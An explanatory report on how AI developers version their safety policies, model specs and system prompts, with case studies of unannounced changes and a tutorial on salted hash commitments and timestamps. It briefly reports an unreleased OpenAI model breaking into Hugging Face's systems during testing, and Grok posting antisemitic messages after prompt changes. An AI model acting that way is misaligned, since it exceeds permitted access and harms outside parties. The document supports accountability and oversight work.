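# Cryptographic commitments to model specifications and safety policies by AI developers

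## The documents, how their versions are kept, and what a silent change is

A cryptographic commitment to a document is a short published value that lets anyone who later receives the text check that its exact wording has not changed. Companies that develop large AI models publish documents on how those models should behave and on the safety rules the companies will follow, and they revise these documents often. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put five versions of its main safety policy into effect between February and July 2026. Customers, regulators, journalists and the companies' own staff rely on the wording of such documents, and they mostly learn of revisions from the developer's announcements. A commitment would help them detect unannounced revisions.

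### Three kinds of document

A model specification, or model spec, describes how a developer intends its models to behave. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a 2026 post by Chan for the research organisation GovAI, cites a rule from each: OpenAI's models should never generate sexual content involving minors, and Anthropic's Claude should avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, the Model Spec also contains public commitments by the company on training intent and deployment constraints, which nobody can test by chatting with the model. Chan found published specs only from OpenAI and Anthropic, and left it unclear whether the rules Google DeepMind once wrote for Sparrow, an early research chatbot, still apply to its models.

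A system prompt is the set of instructions that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the user's messages each time the model runs. The prompts that Anthropic published for its Claude apps in 2024 and 2025, for example, identify the model as Claude, made by Anthropic, and give the current date. Prompts and specs can both describe intended behaviour, but Chan distinguishes them because a prompt usually includes operational details, such as the tools available to the model, while developers usually write a spec for human readers, and the model may not have access to it while running. The difference matters for detection because an edit to a prompt can alter the next conversation, whereas an edit to a spec reaches the model later, through training, or never.

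A safety framework is a developer's policy on testing for severe risks and on the safeguards that must follow. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches one of these thresholds until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published frameworks as of December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. All twelve frameworks provide for their own revision, so revision is expected, and a scheme that treated every change as a breach of faith would be useless.

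### How developers keep versions now

Anthropic has the most explicit rules. Under the governance section of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, record the differences in a changelog, and keep the current version on its website. The clause does not require advance notice. It also does not require the company to keep old versions online or to publish anything that would let readers check that an old copy is genuine.

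Anthropic does more than the clause requires. Its policy page links to dated copies of the policy, and most of the recent ones come with a redline, a copy that marks each insertion and deletion. Version 3.2 took effect on 29 April 2026, version 3.3 on 26 May and version 3.4 on 8 July. The page's update date is 2 December 2026, but the latest version on it is still 3.4. The date can change without a new version of the policy because Anthropic also uses the page for news about companion documents.

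Redlines matter because a list of changes is only a summary, written by someone with an interest in how it reads. For version 3.1, Anthropic announced on the page two updates to the text, plus smaller edits for style and clarity. Its changelog inside the policy lists a third point, about how the company uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, which are its published assessments of the danger its models pose. Anthropic also said on the page that neither update significantly changes the substance, but wrote in the changelog that the revised threshold for automated AI research "involves some substantive changes". These differences aren't sinister, and a reader with the redline could check the changes in minutes. But a reader who relied on the announcement alone would have missed the third point, and version 3.0, a complete rewrite, had no redline on the page.

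A scheme covering only the RSP would leave out the document where many of Anthropic's specific promises now are. Since version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic has set out many of its concrete plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it revises on a separate schedule. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a careful archive of former goals. One of them was to build an internal method for attacking the company's own safeguards that would match the outsiders it pays to find flaws. Anthropic set the goal on 19 February 2026, completed it on 6 October and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October.

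OpenAI publishes Model Spec versions at dated web addresses, but a large revision can still be hard to follow, as the version of 29 October 2026 shows. An earlier edition, introduced in OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, had headings such as "Chain of command", the ranking of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and "Seek the truth together". The October version regrouped everything under five values: faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, both named in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, along with honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The chain of command is now in the section on faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI also added a subsection on how models should use context such as earlier conversations, adjusted some default behaviours, and retired much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's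 *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026), an outside reader, used a purpose-made comparison of the old and new texts and found passages moved or reworded piecemeal, with many line edits, most of them improvements. Mowshowitz judged the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice, with the absolute prohibitions unchanged. Some edits were still substantive. OpenAI moved the principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which users cannot override, to the user level, which they can, and disclosed the move in its changelog. Mowshowitz objected more strongly to how OpenAI described its cuts to "Love humanity" and "be curious", which had each been a whole section. OpenAI said it was retiring style guidance, and Mowshowitz replied that "Loving humanity is not a 'style'". OpenAI did not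 hide the cuts, so the dispute is about whether it described them fairly. Cryptographic tools can guarantee that both sides are arguing over the same two texts, but they cannot settle that dispute.

Practice is looser for system prompts. Anthropic has posted prompts for its Claude apps in its online documentation since August 2024. In May 2025, xAI began posting the prompts for its chatbot Grok on GitHub, a code-sharing site where the version-control program Git records every edit. Git gives some protection against later changes to that record. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), an essay on tamper-evident records, points out that before a Git user's software accepts an update, it checks that the remote copy still includes everything in the user's own copy. Someone who downloaded the prompts last month would therefore notice if last month's entries vanished, but a first-time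 visitor would not.

In each of these cases, the developer controls the archive. Anthropic could swap the PDF behind an old version number, OpenAI could edit a page at a dated address, and xAI could replace its repository's history, all without leaving a visible sign in the archive. Today the record is protected by copies that other people happen to keep. In May 2026, the line under the title of Anthropic's policy page read "Anticipating and securing against emerging threats that accompany increasingly powerful models". By December it read "A voluntary framework for addressing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". The edit is harmless, since the policy itself already uses the word "voluntary". But the redlines cover the policy and not the page around it, so only someone with a copy of the May page can see the change.

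### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different files that share one. The most widely used function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb307d78094. Changing "dog" to "cog" produces a hash that begins e4c4d8f3bf76b692, and the remaining characters differ just as much. Replacing a single "will" with "may" in the 21 pages of RSP 3.4 would change its hash just as thoroughly.

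People mostly use hashes to check that a download has arrived intact, but *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* supposes that the reader distrusts the sender. If the sender states a file's hash in advance, the sender cannot later deliver a different file as the promised one. This makes a hash useful against an author who might want to revise a text quietly. This protection does not last forever. SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but by 2017 researchers had shown a practical way to produce two files with the same SHA-1 hash. A record meant to hold for decades would need fresh hashes from newer functions along the way.

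A hash also changes when an edit doesn't affect the document's meaning. Correcting a typo changes it as completely as deleting a safety commitment does, and so does exporting the same text to a new PDF. If the document is a web page, as the Model Spec is, adding a menu could change the page's hash even if every rule stayed the same. A developer would therefore have to specify exactly which file counts as the document, and readers would have to treat a changed hash as a reason to compare the texts, not as proof of wrongdoing.

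A hash alone does not show who published it, so a developer can add a digital signature. The developer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature on the document's hash, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the document. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key, so the developer cannot easily disown what it signed. If two different texts labelled version 3.4 both have valid signatures, the developer has either issued two versions under one name or lost control of its key. A signature does not prove when a document was signed, because a developer can sign a file today and put last year's date on it.

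### Three separate questions

The claim that a company is keeping its word is much larger than the claim that the text has not changed. Three questions separate the two claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Comparing hashes shows almost conclusively whether the text has changed, provided that someone other than the developer has kept the earlier hash.

A published system prompt is the one in use if it exactly matches the text placed before the user's message when the model runs. Chan suggests that developers could let outsiders check this with statements signed by the hardware. It is less clear what it means for a model spec to be in use, because developers sometimes use a spec directly in training and sometimes only to guide the staff who decide which behaviours to train. A version of a safety framework is in use if people in the company consult it when they decide whether to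 release a model, which no computer records by default.

An authentic, current document does not guarantee that the model or the company will act on it as written. When OpenAI published the October 2026 Spec, it conceded that its current models did not yet fully reflect it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on Reuters. The RSP lets the officer who oversees it make judgment calls on how to interpret and apply it, so two officers could read the same text differently.

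### Kinds of silent change

A silent change is a change to a document, or to the instructions in use, that the developer does not announce or leaves out of its announced list of changes. It need not be dishonest. For example, staff might fix a typo or an engineer might edit a prompt without telling anyone. Silent changes can happen in at least five ways, which require different evidence.

- **An edited page.** The developer alters the text but keeps the address and the version number. Anyone who saved the earlier hash can detect this, and signatures on both texts would make it hard to deny.
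- **An incomplete list of changes.** The developer publishes a new version openly, with a new number, but its summary omits something. The two announcements of RSP 3.1 are a mild case. A new hash is no help here, since everyone already knows the text has changed. Readers need authentic copies of both versions and the patience to compare them, or software that will do it for them.
- **A backdated version.** The developer adds a file to the archive today with an earlier effective date, so that a rule appears to have been in force when it was not. The date on a document is only more text. Exposing this requires a record, made at the time by someone else, of which versions then existed.
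- **A different prompt in production.** The published prompt stays exactly as it was while the servers run another one. The person responsible may not even have had permission. Chan notes that xAI's safety framework of August 2025 described no measures against unauthorised prompt changes, although one had led Grok to make antisemitic comments the month before. Comparing published files will never reveal this kind of change.
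- **A change to a document that the public has never seen.** Companies also run on internal rules, and some of these surface late. Anthropic released an updated policy on reporting breaches of the RSP to its staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. During the weeks between, outsiders had no way to know which text applied. Had the company published the hash in February, they could at least have confirmed in March that the posted text was the one staff had received.

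## Cases in which policies and prompts changed without full notice

Since 2024, outsiders have compared texts or questioned models and found several cases in which an AI developer changed a policy or prompt without disclosing everything that had changed. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework is the easiest case to examine because both versions and the company's own list of changes are public.

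### OpenAI's tests of fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. It matters for safety testing because a model retrained for one dangerous task may show abilities that ordinary prompting does not bring out. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI committed to testing its base models and also "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place", meaning models specialised for each kind of misuse, with the safeguards off.

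Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) committed the company to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its most capable settings and with the best supporting software available. Testers should tailor these measures to the access an attacker is likely to have, for example by fine-tuning the model "if the weights will be released". Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can retrain it. OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models private, so the new wording no longer ordinarily required tests with fine-tuning.

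The document still covered fine-tuning, and OpenAI listed letting customers fine-tune a model among the changes that can call for a new assessment. But it added in a footnote that a model fine-tuned from one below the "High" threshold normally needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to think its capabilities have grown significantly.

OpenAI announced version 2 of its Preparedness Framework and listed twelve changes in an appendix, none of which mentions fine-tuning. The sixth covers the passage that OpenAI had narrowed, but describes the change as "more detail on our capability elicitation approach". The accompanying post, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presents the revision as a set of targeted improvements and doesn't mention the dropped tests. Someone who read only the list and the post would probably have concluded that testing had become more thorough.

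Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the omission within a day and wrote on X that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). He was still happy overall to see an update, which had probably taken a lot of work and "wasn't strictly required". Goldman and Kahn give no reply from OpenAI about the omission. The company could fairly point out that it introduced the list as "key changes" and never called it complete. But the list included the removal of the labels "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had played no operational role, so lack of space is a poor explanation for the omission.

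In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the framework's appendix as a changelog because "It is incomplete." He particularly objected to the loss of "unknown unknowns", a separate category in the 2023 version for dangers that nobody had yet identified and that OpenAI was to search for continually. Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz thought this amounted to waiting until a danger is known and then revising the framework, which defeats the purpose of the old category.

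Reading the two versions side by side turns up further changes missing from the list:

- In 2023 OpenAI promised to run its evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubled. In 2025 it promised them before deployment, with a check during development only if its own forecasts justified one.
- In 2023 it wrote that qualified independent third parties would audit its evaluations. In 2025 it promised outside evaluation of a model's capabilities only where it judged that a deployment warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

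Either change may be sensible. Frequent releases make heavy testing at every step burdensome, and OpenAI cited the faster pace of releases as a reason to rely more on automated tests. Still, the twelfth item in the list, on clarifying governance, gives readers no reason to look for a weaker audit promise.

By contrast, OpenAI did announce that it was removing persuasion, the risk that models could manipulate people on a large scale, from the framework. Experts debated the decision in the press the next day. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that it was a mistake, while a safety researcher who asked not to be named thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service. Their article included no similar debate about the audit clause. A developer's list of changes strongly influences which changes people debate.

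### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, used AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to classify risk. It classed the company's models at the time as ASL-2 and the next level of risk as ASL-3. Anthropic also said it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". This was useful because a company that must write its next set of rules in advance cannot fit them to a model it has already built.

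In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published the same day, reported that the current policy did not publicly define ASL-4. Anthropic had revised the policy in October 2024 so that the levels stood for increasingly strict sets of safeguards and the company no longer had to define each one in advance. A commenter on the article described the new approach as a commitment to redefine the thresholds once a new level is reached.

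In response, an Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, and to the past versions and descriptions of major changes on the company's website. The main version history did not explicitly mention the dropped promise, but a redline linked from the same page discussed it. Obsolete amended its article after publication to make that clear. The published redline makes the charge that Anthropic dropped the promise "quietly" much weaker.

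After publication, Anthropic also replied that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but held that the original promise went further. Anthropic had promised that, before training an ASL-3 model, it would define both the thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model is approaching them. The thresholds in the current policy were high-level, and the detailed tests were missing.

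Arguably, the old promise also did not yet have to be fulfilled, because Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution and had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold requiring them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article asked whether, on that reading, Anthropic had technically broken its original commitment, but accepted that the commitment had changed.

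The spokesperson also rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could update its commitments at any time, citing the set procedure of board approval in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That procedure addresses concerns about carelessness but not about notice, since a board can properly approve a change that few outsiders hear about. Obsolete called for Anthropic to flag more clearly any change important enough to go to the Trust, which would have put this change in the summary rather than only in the redline.

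### Grok's system prompt

The incidents at xAI involved system prompts, the instructions given to a running model, and in the first two the public had no official text to compare them with. In February 2025, within a week of Grok 3's launch, users got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, which included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied on X that an employee had added the line without asking anyone and that the company had since removed it.

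In the second incident, on 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and users noticed within hours. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation early on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's code review. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

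xAI's public prompt repository made some later edits easy to follow, but it was a poor guide to all the instructions Grok was receiving on 8 July 2025. Early that month, reporters saw in the repository that xAI had added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler, and xAI deleted the line. Four days later, xAI blamed a software update, live for 16 hours, that had mistakenly added a set of outdated instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Chan counts this as an unauthorised prompt change, whereas xAI described it as unintended.

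### Two older cases: military use and weapons

Two earlier changes affected related documents, a usage policy and a statement of company principles. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. The rewritten policy removed the general ban on military use. It had a broader rule against using the service to harm oneself or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. OpenAI said the rewrite made the policy clearer and added product-specific guidance.

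Sam Biddle of The Intercept reported the missing words two days later. OpenAI replied that it had wanted universal principles that are easy to remember and apply. It then told other reporters that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The company added that it was unclear whether the old wording would have allowed such work. The edit therefore had a practical purpose, which OpenAI explained only after Biddle's report.

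On 4 February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which covered weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The principles dated from 2018, when employees had protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. On the same day as the removal, two Google executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, published a post that introduced updated principles and argued that democracies should lead the development of AI. The post did not mention the most important change, the removal of the list. Reporters noticed the removal within hours, and Google referred those who asked about it to the post.

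### RSP version 3.0, a retreat made in the open

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly dropped its unilateral pledge to hold back the training or release of a model if its safeguards were not adequate for the model's capabilities, whatever competitors did. The pledge had appeared in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In version 3.0, Anthropic instead separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

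Anthropic gave its reasons for the decision at the time. It had hoped that other developers and governments would adopt similar rules, but binding rules had mostly not followed. Testing methods had also left it unsure whether models had crossed some thresholds, and it doubted that one company could meet the strictest safeguards alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, defended the decision in an interview with TIME, which reported it as the end of Anthropic's central safety pledge.

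Critics could therefore discuss the change itself without first having to establish that the pledge was gone. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. Painter also worried that without firm thresholds, danger might rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Others thought the company was dropping a promise just as it was becoming burdensome to keep. The notice was imperfect because it lacked a redline, so anyone who wanted to trace a particular sentence had to compare two long documents.

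### OpenAI's rewrite of August 2026

OpenAI announced the next revision of its Preparedness Framework before it had a revised text to publish. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. It gave two reasons. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Early evidence also suggested that a coming model, Astra, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of its two levels.

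Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) both described the framework as dating mostly from 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the version in force, which OpenAI had issued in April 2025 with new categories, thresholds and reports. In that version, OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level, though it did not promise to do so.

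OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have Critical capabilities. From then on it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, but it didn't make that requirement public until eleven days later. It also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. That document's link to the framework still led to the April 2025 announcement.

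OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, set out early guidelines for the evidence OpenAI thought developers should have to produce before continuing a large training run. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI posted on 18 November, explains its safeguards at each stage from research to public release. The announcement thus led that autumn to new practices and guidelines, described in separate posts, while the formal rewrite was still unfinished at the end of September.

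The rewrite coincided with a dispute over whether OpenAI still had a preparedness team. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, traced that claim to the Financial Times and added OpenAI's response that the team remained. An outsider can learn little from the framework about which account is right. In 2023 OpenAI assigned testing, forecasting and a monthly report to a named Preparedness team, but version 2 no longer names the team, and the list of twelve changes omits this too.

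### The cases by kind

| Case | Kind of change | How long before outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework version 2 | Incomplete list of changes | One day |
| ASL-4 promise | Change shown in a redline but not flagged in the main version history | About seven months |
| OpenAI's military-use ban | Edited page, described as a clarification | Two days |
| Google's weapons pledge | Announced update that left out the main deletion | Hours |
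| Grok, February and May 2025 | Unauthorised edit to an unpublished prompt | Within a week; within hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Outdated instructions added to the running system by mistake | Bad output within a day; xAI's explanation after four more |
| RSP version 3.0 | Change announced with reasons | None |
| OpenAI's rewrite of August 2026 | New practice in force before a new policy text | Eleven days for the added monitoring of Astra |

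The most common problem in the policy cases is a true announcement that leaves out something important. Nobody in these cases backdated a document, and nobody is known to have swapped the file behind an old version number. The short delays in the table may not be typical, since it only includes changes that people noticed. They often noticed because a reporter or a former employee already knew the old wording, or because a chatbot started behaving strangely in public.

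## Commitment schemes and how they fix a text that is not yet public

Outsiders cannot remember the wording of a text they have never seen, so they cannot check, for example, how OpenAI's monitoring rule for Astra read during the eleven days before the company made it public. Withdrawn texts cause a similar problem. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how twelve developers revise their safety frameworks, examines Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its main policy. The framework's changelog describes four versions, but Anthropic has removed the three earlier texts from the portal, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

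A commitment scheme lets a developer publish a short value while a text is still private, and later prove that the text it releases is the one it had when it published the value. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) compares this to leaving a sealed document with a third party, except that anyone can copy the commitment and nobody has to guard it.

### The definition

To commit to a text m, the developer picks a random value r, computes c = Commit(m; r) and publishes c. To open the commitment, it releases m and r. Anyone can then compute Commit(m; r) and check whether the result is c.

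The scheme must be binding and hiding. *Topics in Cryptography* (Rotem, 2023) defines each property as a game against an attacker with realistic computing power.

- **Binding.** The attacker is the author. It wins if it can produce a single c and two openings, (m₀, r₀) and (m₁, r₁), that both give c although m₀ and m₁ are different texts. The scheme is binding if every realistic attacker has only a negligible chance of winning.
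- **Hiding.** The attacker is a reader. It chooses two texts, m₀ and m₁, and receives a commitment to one of them, picked by a coin flip. It then guesses which. The scheme is hiding if no realistic attacker can be right with a probability more than negligibly above one half.

"Negligible" means the chance shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as the security parameter λ grows. Here λ is the length of the random value in bits. The hiding game is a demanding test because the attacker already knows both candidate texts. Someone who has read a policy and wants to know how one blank is filled in is in much the same position.

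No commitment scheme can be both hiding and binding against someone with unlimited computing power. If only one text fits the commitment c, an attacker can find it by trying every text with every random value r. If several texts fit, the author can find a second one and open c to that text instead.

### Building one from a hash

The obvious way to commit to a text m is to publish its bare hash, c = SHA-256(m). This is binding, because opening it in two ways would require finding two texts with the same hash. But Dodis (2012), in *Introduction to Cryptography*, points out that a hash function can make such pairs infeasible to find and still leak partial information about its input. A bare hash also fails the hiding game, because the attacker can hash both candidate texts and see which one matches.

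In April 2026, Anthropic published fifteen bare hashes in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Each was the hash of a report or a working exploit for a software flaw that Anthropic was not yet ready to disclose. The paper used SHA-3-224, a newer function with a 224-bit output, and mentioned no random value. Leaving one out was probably harmless, since nobody is likely to guess an entire exploit exactly.

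They also warned that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Anyone can rule out empty files, because the SHA-3-224 hash of an empty file always begins 6b4e0342 and none of the fifteen does. Anyone could also uncover a secret short enough to guess by hashing each guess and comparing the result with the fifteen hashes.

The remedy is to hash the text together with a salt, a random value that the author keeps secret until the opening:

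c = SHA-256(r || m)

Here r, the salt, is 256 random bits (32 bytes), and || means that r and m are joined end to end. The salt's length must be fixed. Otherwise, a developer that committed to a text beginning "15 serious incidents will trigger a pause" could later claim that the "1" was the last byte of the salt and that the text began "5 serious incidents". The hashed bytes would be the same, so the hash would still match, and the developer would have opened one commitment in two ways without breaking SHA-256.

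Binding rests on the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash. Hiding rests on the salt being unpredictable and on the hash revealing nothing useful about its input. Rotem analyses a nearly identical construction, with the salt after the text, by treating the hash function as a perfectly random function that an attacker can only query. When the salt and the output are both λ bits long, an attacker who makes q queries has:

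- a chance of at most 1/2 + q/(2^λ − q) of winning the hiding game;
- a chance of at most (q² + 1)/2^λ of breaking binding.

For λ = 256, even 2⁸⁰ queries give the reader an advantage of about 2⁻¹⁷⁶ and the author at most about a 2⁻⁹⁶ chance of cheating successfully. The author's task is easier because any two matching hashes are enough, whereas the reader must guess one particular salt. These bounds are proved for an ideal hash function, so applying them to SHA-256 requires assuming that it behaves enough like one.

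Pedersen commitments, an alternative to hash-based commitments, hide the text even from a reader with unlimited computing power. But they need a public parameter, and a developer who generated it dishonestly could open a commitment to any value. SHA-256 is a public standard with no parameter for the developer to choose, so it is the better fit when readers distrust the developer.

### A framework with one secret number

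Suppose a developer publishes its safety framework with one figure missing: "We will not release a model that scores above __ per cent on our internal biology test." It withholds the figure so that nobody training the model can aim just below it, and promises to reveal it in a year. The figure can be anything from 0.1 to 100.0 in steps of 0.1, so it has 1,000 possible values.

If the developer publishes a bare hash of the completed sentence, an outsider can fill in 0.1, hash the result, compare it with the published hash, and repeat with 0.2 and so on until one matches. This takes at most 1,000 hashes, and about 500 on average, which a laptop can compute in well under a second. The strength of SHA-256 doesn't prevent this, because the outsider never has to reverse the hash.

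With a 256-bit salt, the outsider would have to try each of the 1,000 sentences with 2²⁵⁶ possible salts, or about 10⁷⁷. A machine computing a trillion trillion hashes a second would need more than 10⁴⁵ years to try them all for one sentence. A year later, the developer releases the figure and the salt, and anyone can check them by computing a single hash.

A 20-bit salt would be too short, because the search would take only about a billion hashes. The developer also needs a new salt for each commitment. If it reused the salt for next year's threshold, opening this year's commitment would reveal that salt, and outsiders would again need only 1,000 guesses. The developer must also keep the salt, because it can never open the commitment without it, and outsiders cannot tell an honest loss from a refusal.

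### Which bytes count as the text

An opening succeeds only if the reader hashes exactly the same bytes as the author. Exporting a PDF again usually changes its bytes because the software writes the time of creation into the file. Plain text files that look identical on screen can also differ. Windows and Unix mark the end of a line differently, and Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, allows "é" to be either one character or an "e" followed by an accent.

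Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text at the same address or under the same version name, with no new identifier. The cases in the previous section included no such swap. A hash of the file would have flagged all nine, but also every harmless re-export. For each version, Zhu kept the published file, its SHA-256 hash and an extracted plain text, so that readers can tell a changed text from a re-export.

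A developer could commit to a file and its text separately. *AEX* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking what happens to requests sent to AI services, similarly uses one hash for the request as the customer sees it and an optional second hash for the request that is run after a fixed clean-up. For a policy, the first hash would cover the PDF, and the second would cover the plain text produced by published rules, such as one character encoding, one kind of line ending and no spaces at the ends of lines. If only the first hash changed, readers would know that the wording was the same.

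The rules must not discard anything that carries meaning. If they dropped formatting, a sentence and its struck-through version would have the same hash. If they dropped footnotes, the hash would not cover passages like OpenAI's exception for fine-tuned models.

Another option is to hash only part of the file. In C2PA, an industry standard for recording the origin of images and other media, software hashes either the raw data of a non-media file or defined ranges of its bytes (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*). A developer could leave the creation time out of the hashed ranges, but it could then alter anything else outside those ranges without detection. It is simpler to keep the official version as a plain text file, commit to that, and label the PDF and the web page as copies.

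### Proving the date

The value c does not show when it was made. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing commitments somewhere with a reliable publication date, such as a newspaper or the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. So many people keep copies of these publications that nobody could add an entry later without being noticed.

A trusted timestamp shows that a commitment existed by a certain date. The developer sends the commitment, but not the text, to an online timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the commitment and time together. The developer cannot get a signature with last year's date unless the service cooperates or loses control of its key. Using several unrelated services reduces the risk from any one of them. If the developer backdated a version, the lack of a timestamp from the claimed date would expose it.

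A timestamp shows that a text existed by a certain moment, but not that the text was new then or that anyone was following it. An author can prove that a document is no older than a certain date by including something nobody could have known earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a "beacon" that publishes new random numbers every few minutes. Kroll and colleagues discuss it as a source of fair random choices for lotteries and similar decisions, but a developer could also copy the latest number into a policy just before committing to the policy.

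### When hash functions fail

The date of a commitment matters even more once people can produce collisions for its hash function, as they can for SHA-1. In 2017, researchers created two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest developer could use this kind of attack to prepare a strict policy and a lax one with the same hash, publish the hash, and decide later which policy to reveal. The attack does not help anyone find a second text that matches the hash of an honest document written years earlier. A SHA-1 commitment reliably dated to 2000 would therefore still be fairly good evidence, while one made today would be very weak evidence.

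A developer can renew its commitments before the old hash function becomes unsafe. It hashes the text, the old commitment and the old timestamp with a newer function, adding a fresh salt if the text is still secret, and has the result timestamped. It could also use two functions from the start, such as SHA-256 and SHA3-256, with a separate salt for each. To cheat, it would then have to find two texts that both matched both hashes. However, a leak through either hash would reveal the secret text.

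Cryptographers normally plan replacements before they are needed. Carlini and colleagues recall that the competition to design SHA-3 began in 2006, although SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, was unbroken then and still is. AI may shorten the time available for such planning. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use or targets SHA-256. But timestamps depend on signatures as well as hashes, so an archive meant to last needs a way to replace both.

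### Revealing some clauses and withholding others

A developer that commits to a whole document with a single hash must later reveal all of it or none of it, though it will often want to reveal only part. Anthropic, for example, removed passages from the public version of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview because it expected them to help people misuse AI or to reveal commercially sensitive information. It gave the missing text to an internal group, the Stress-Testing Team. If Anthropic later published a fuller version, outsiders would have no cryptographic way to check that the restored passages were the original ones.

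A developer can solve this by hashing each clause separately. For clause i of n, with text mᵢ and its own salt rᵢ, it computes

hᵢ = SHA-256(rᵢ || i || n || mᵢ)

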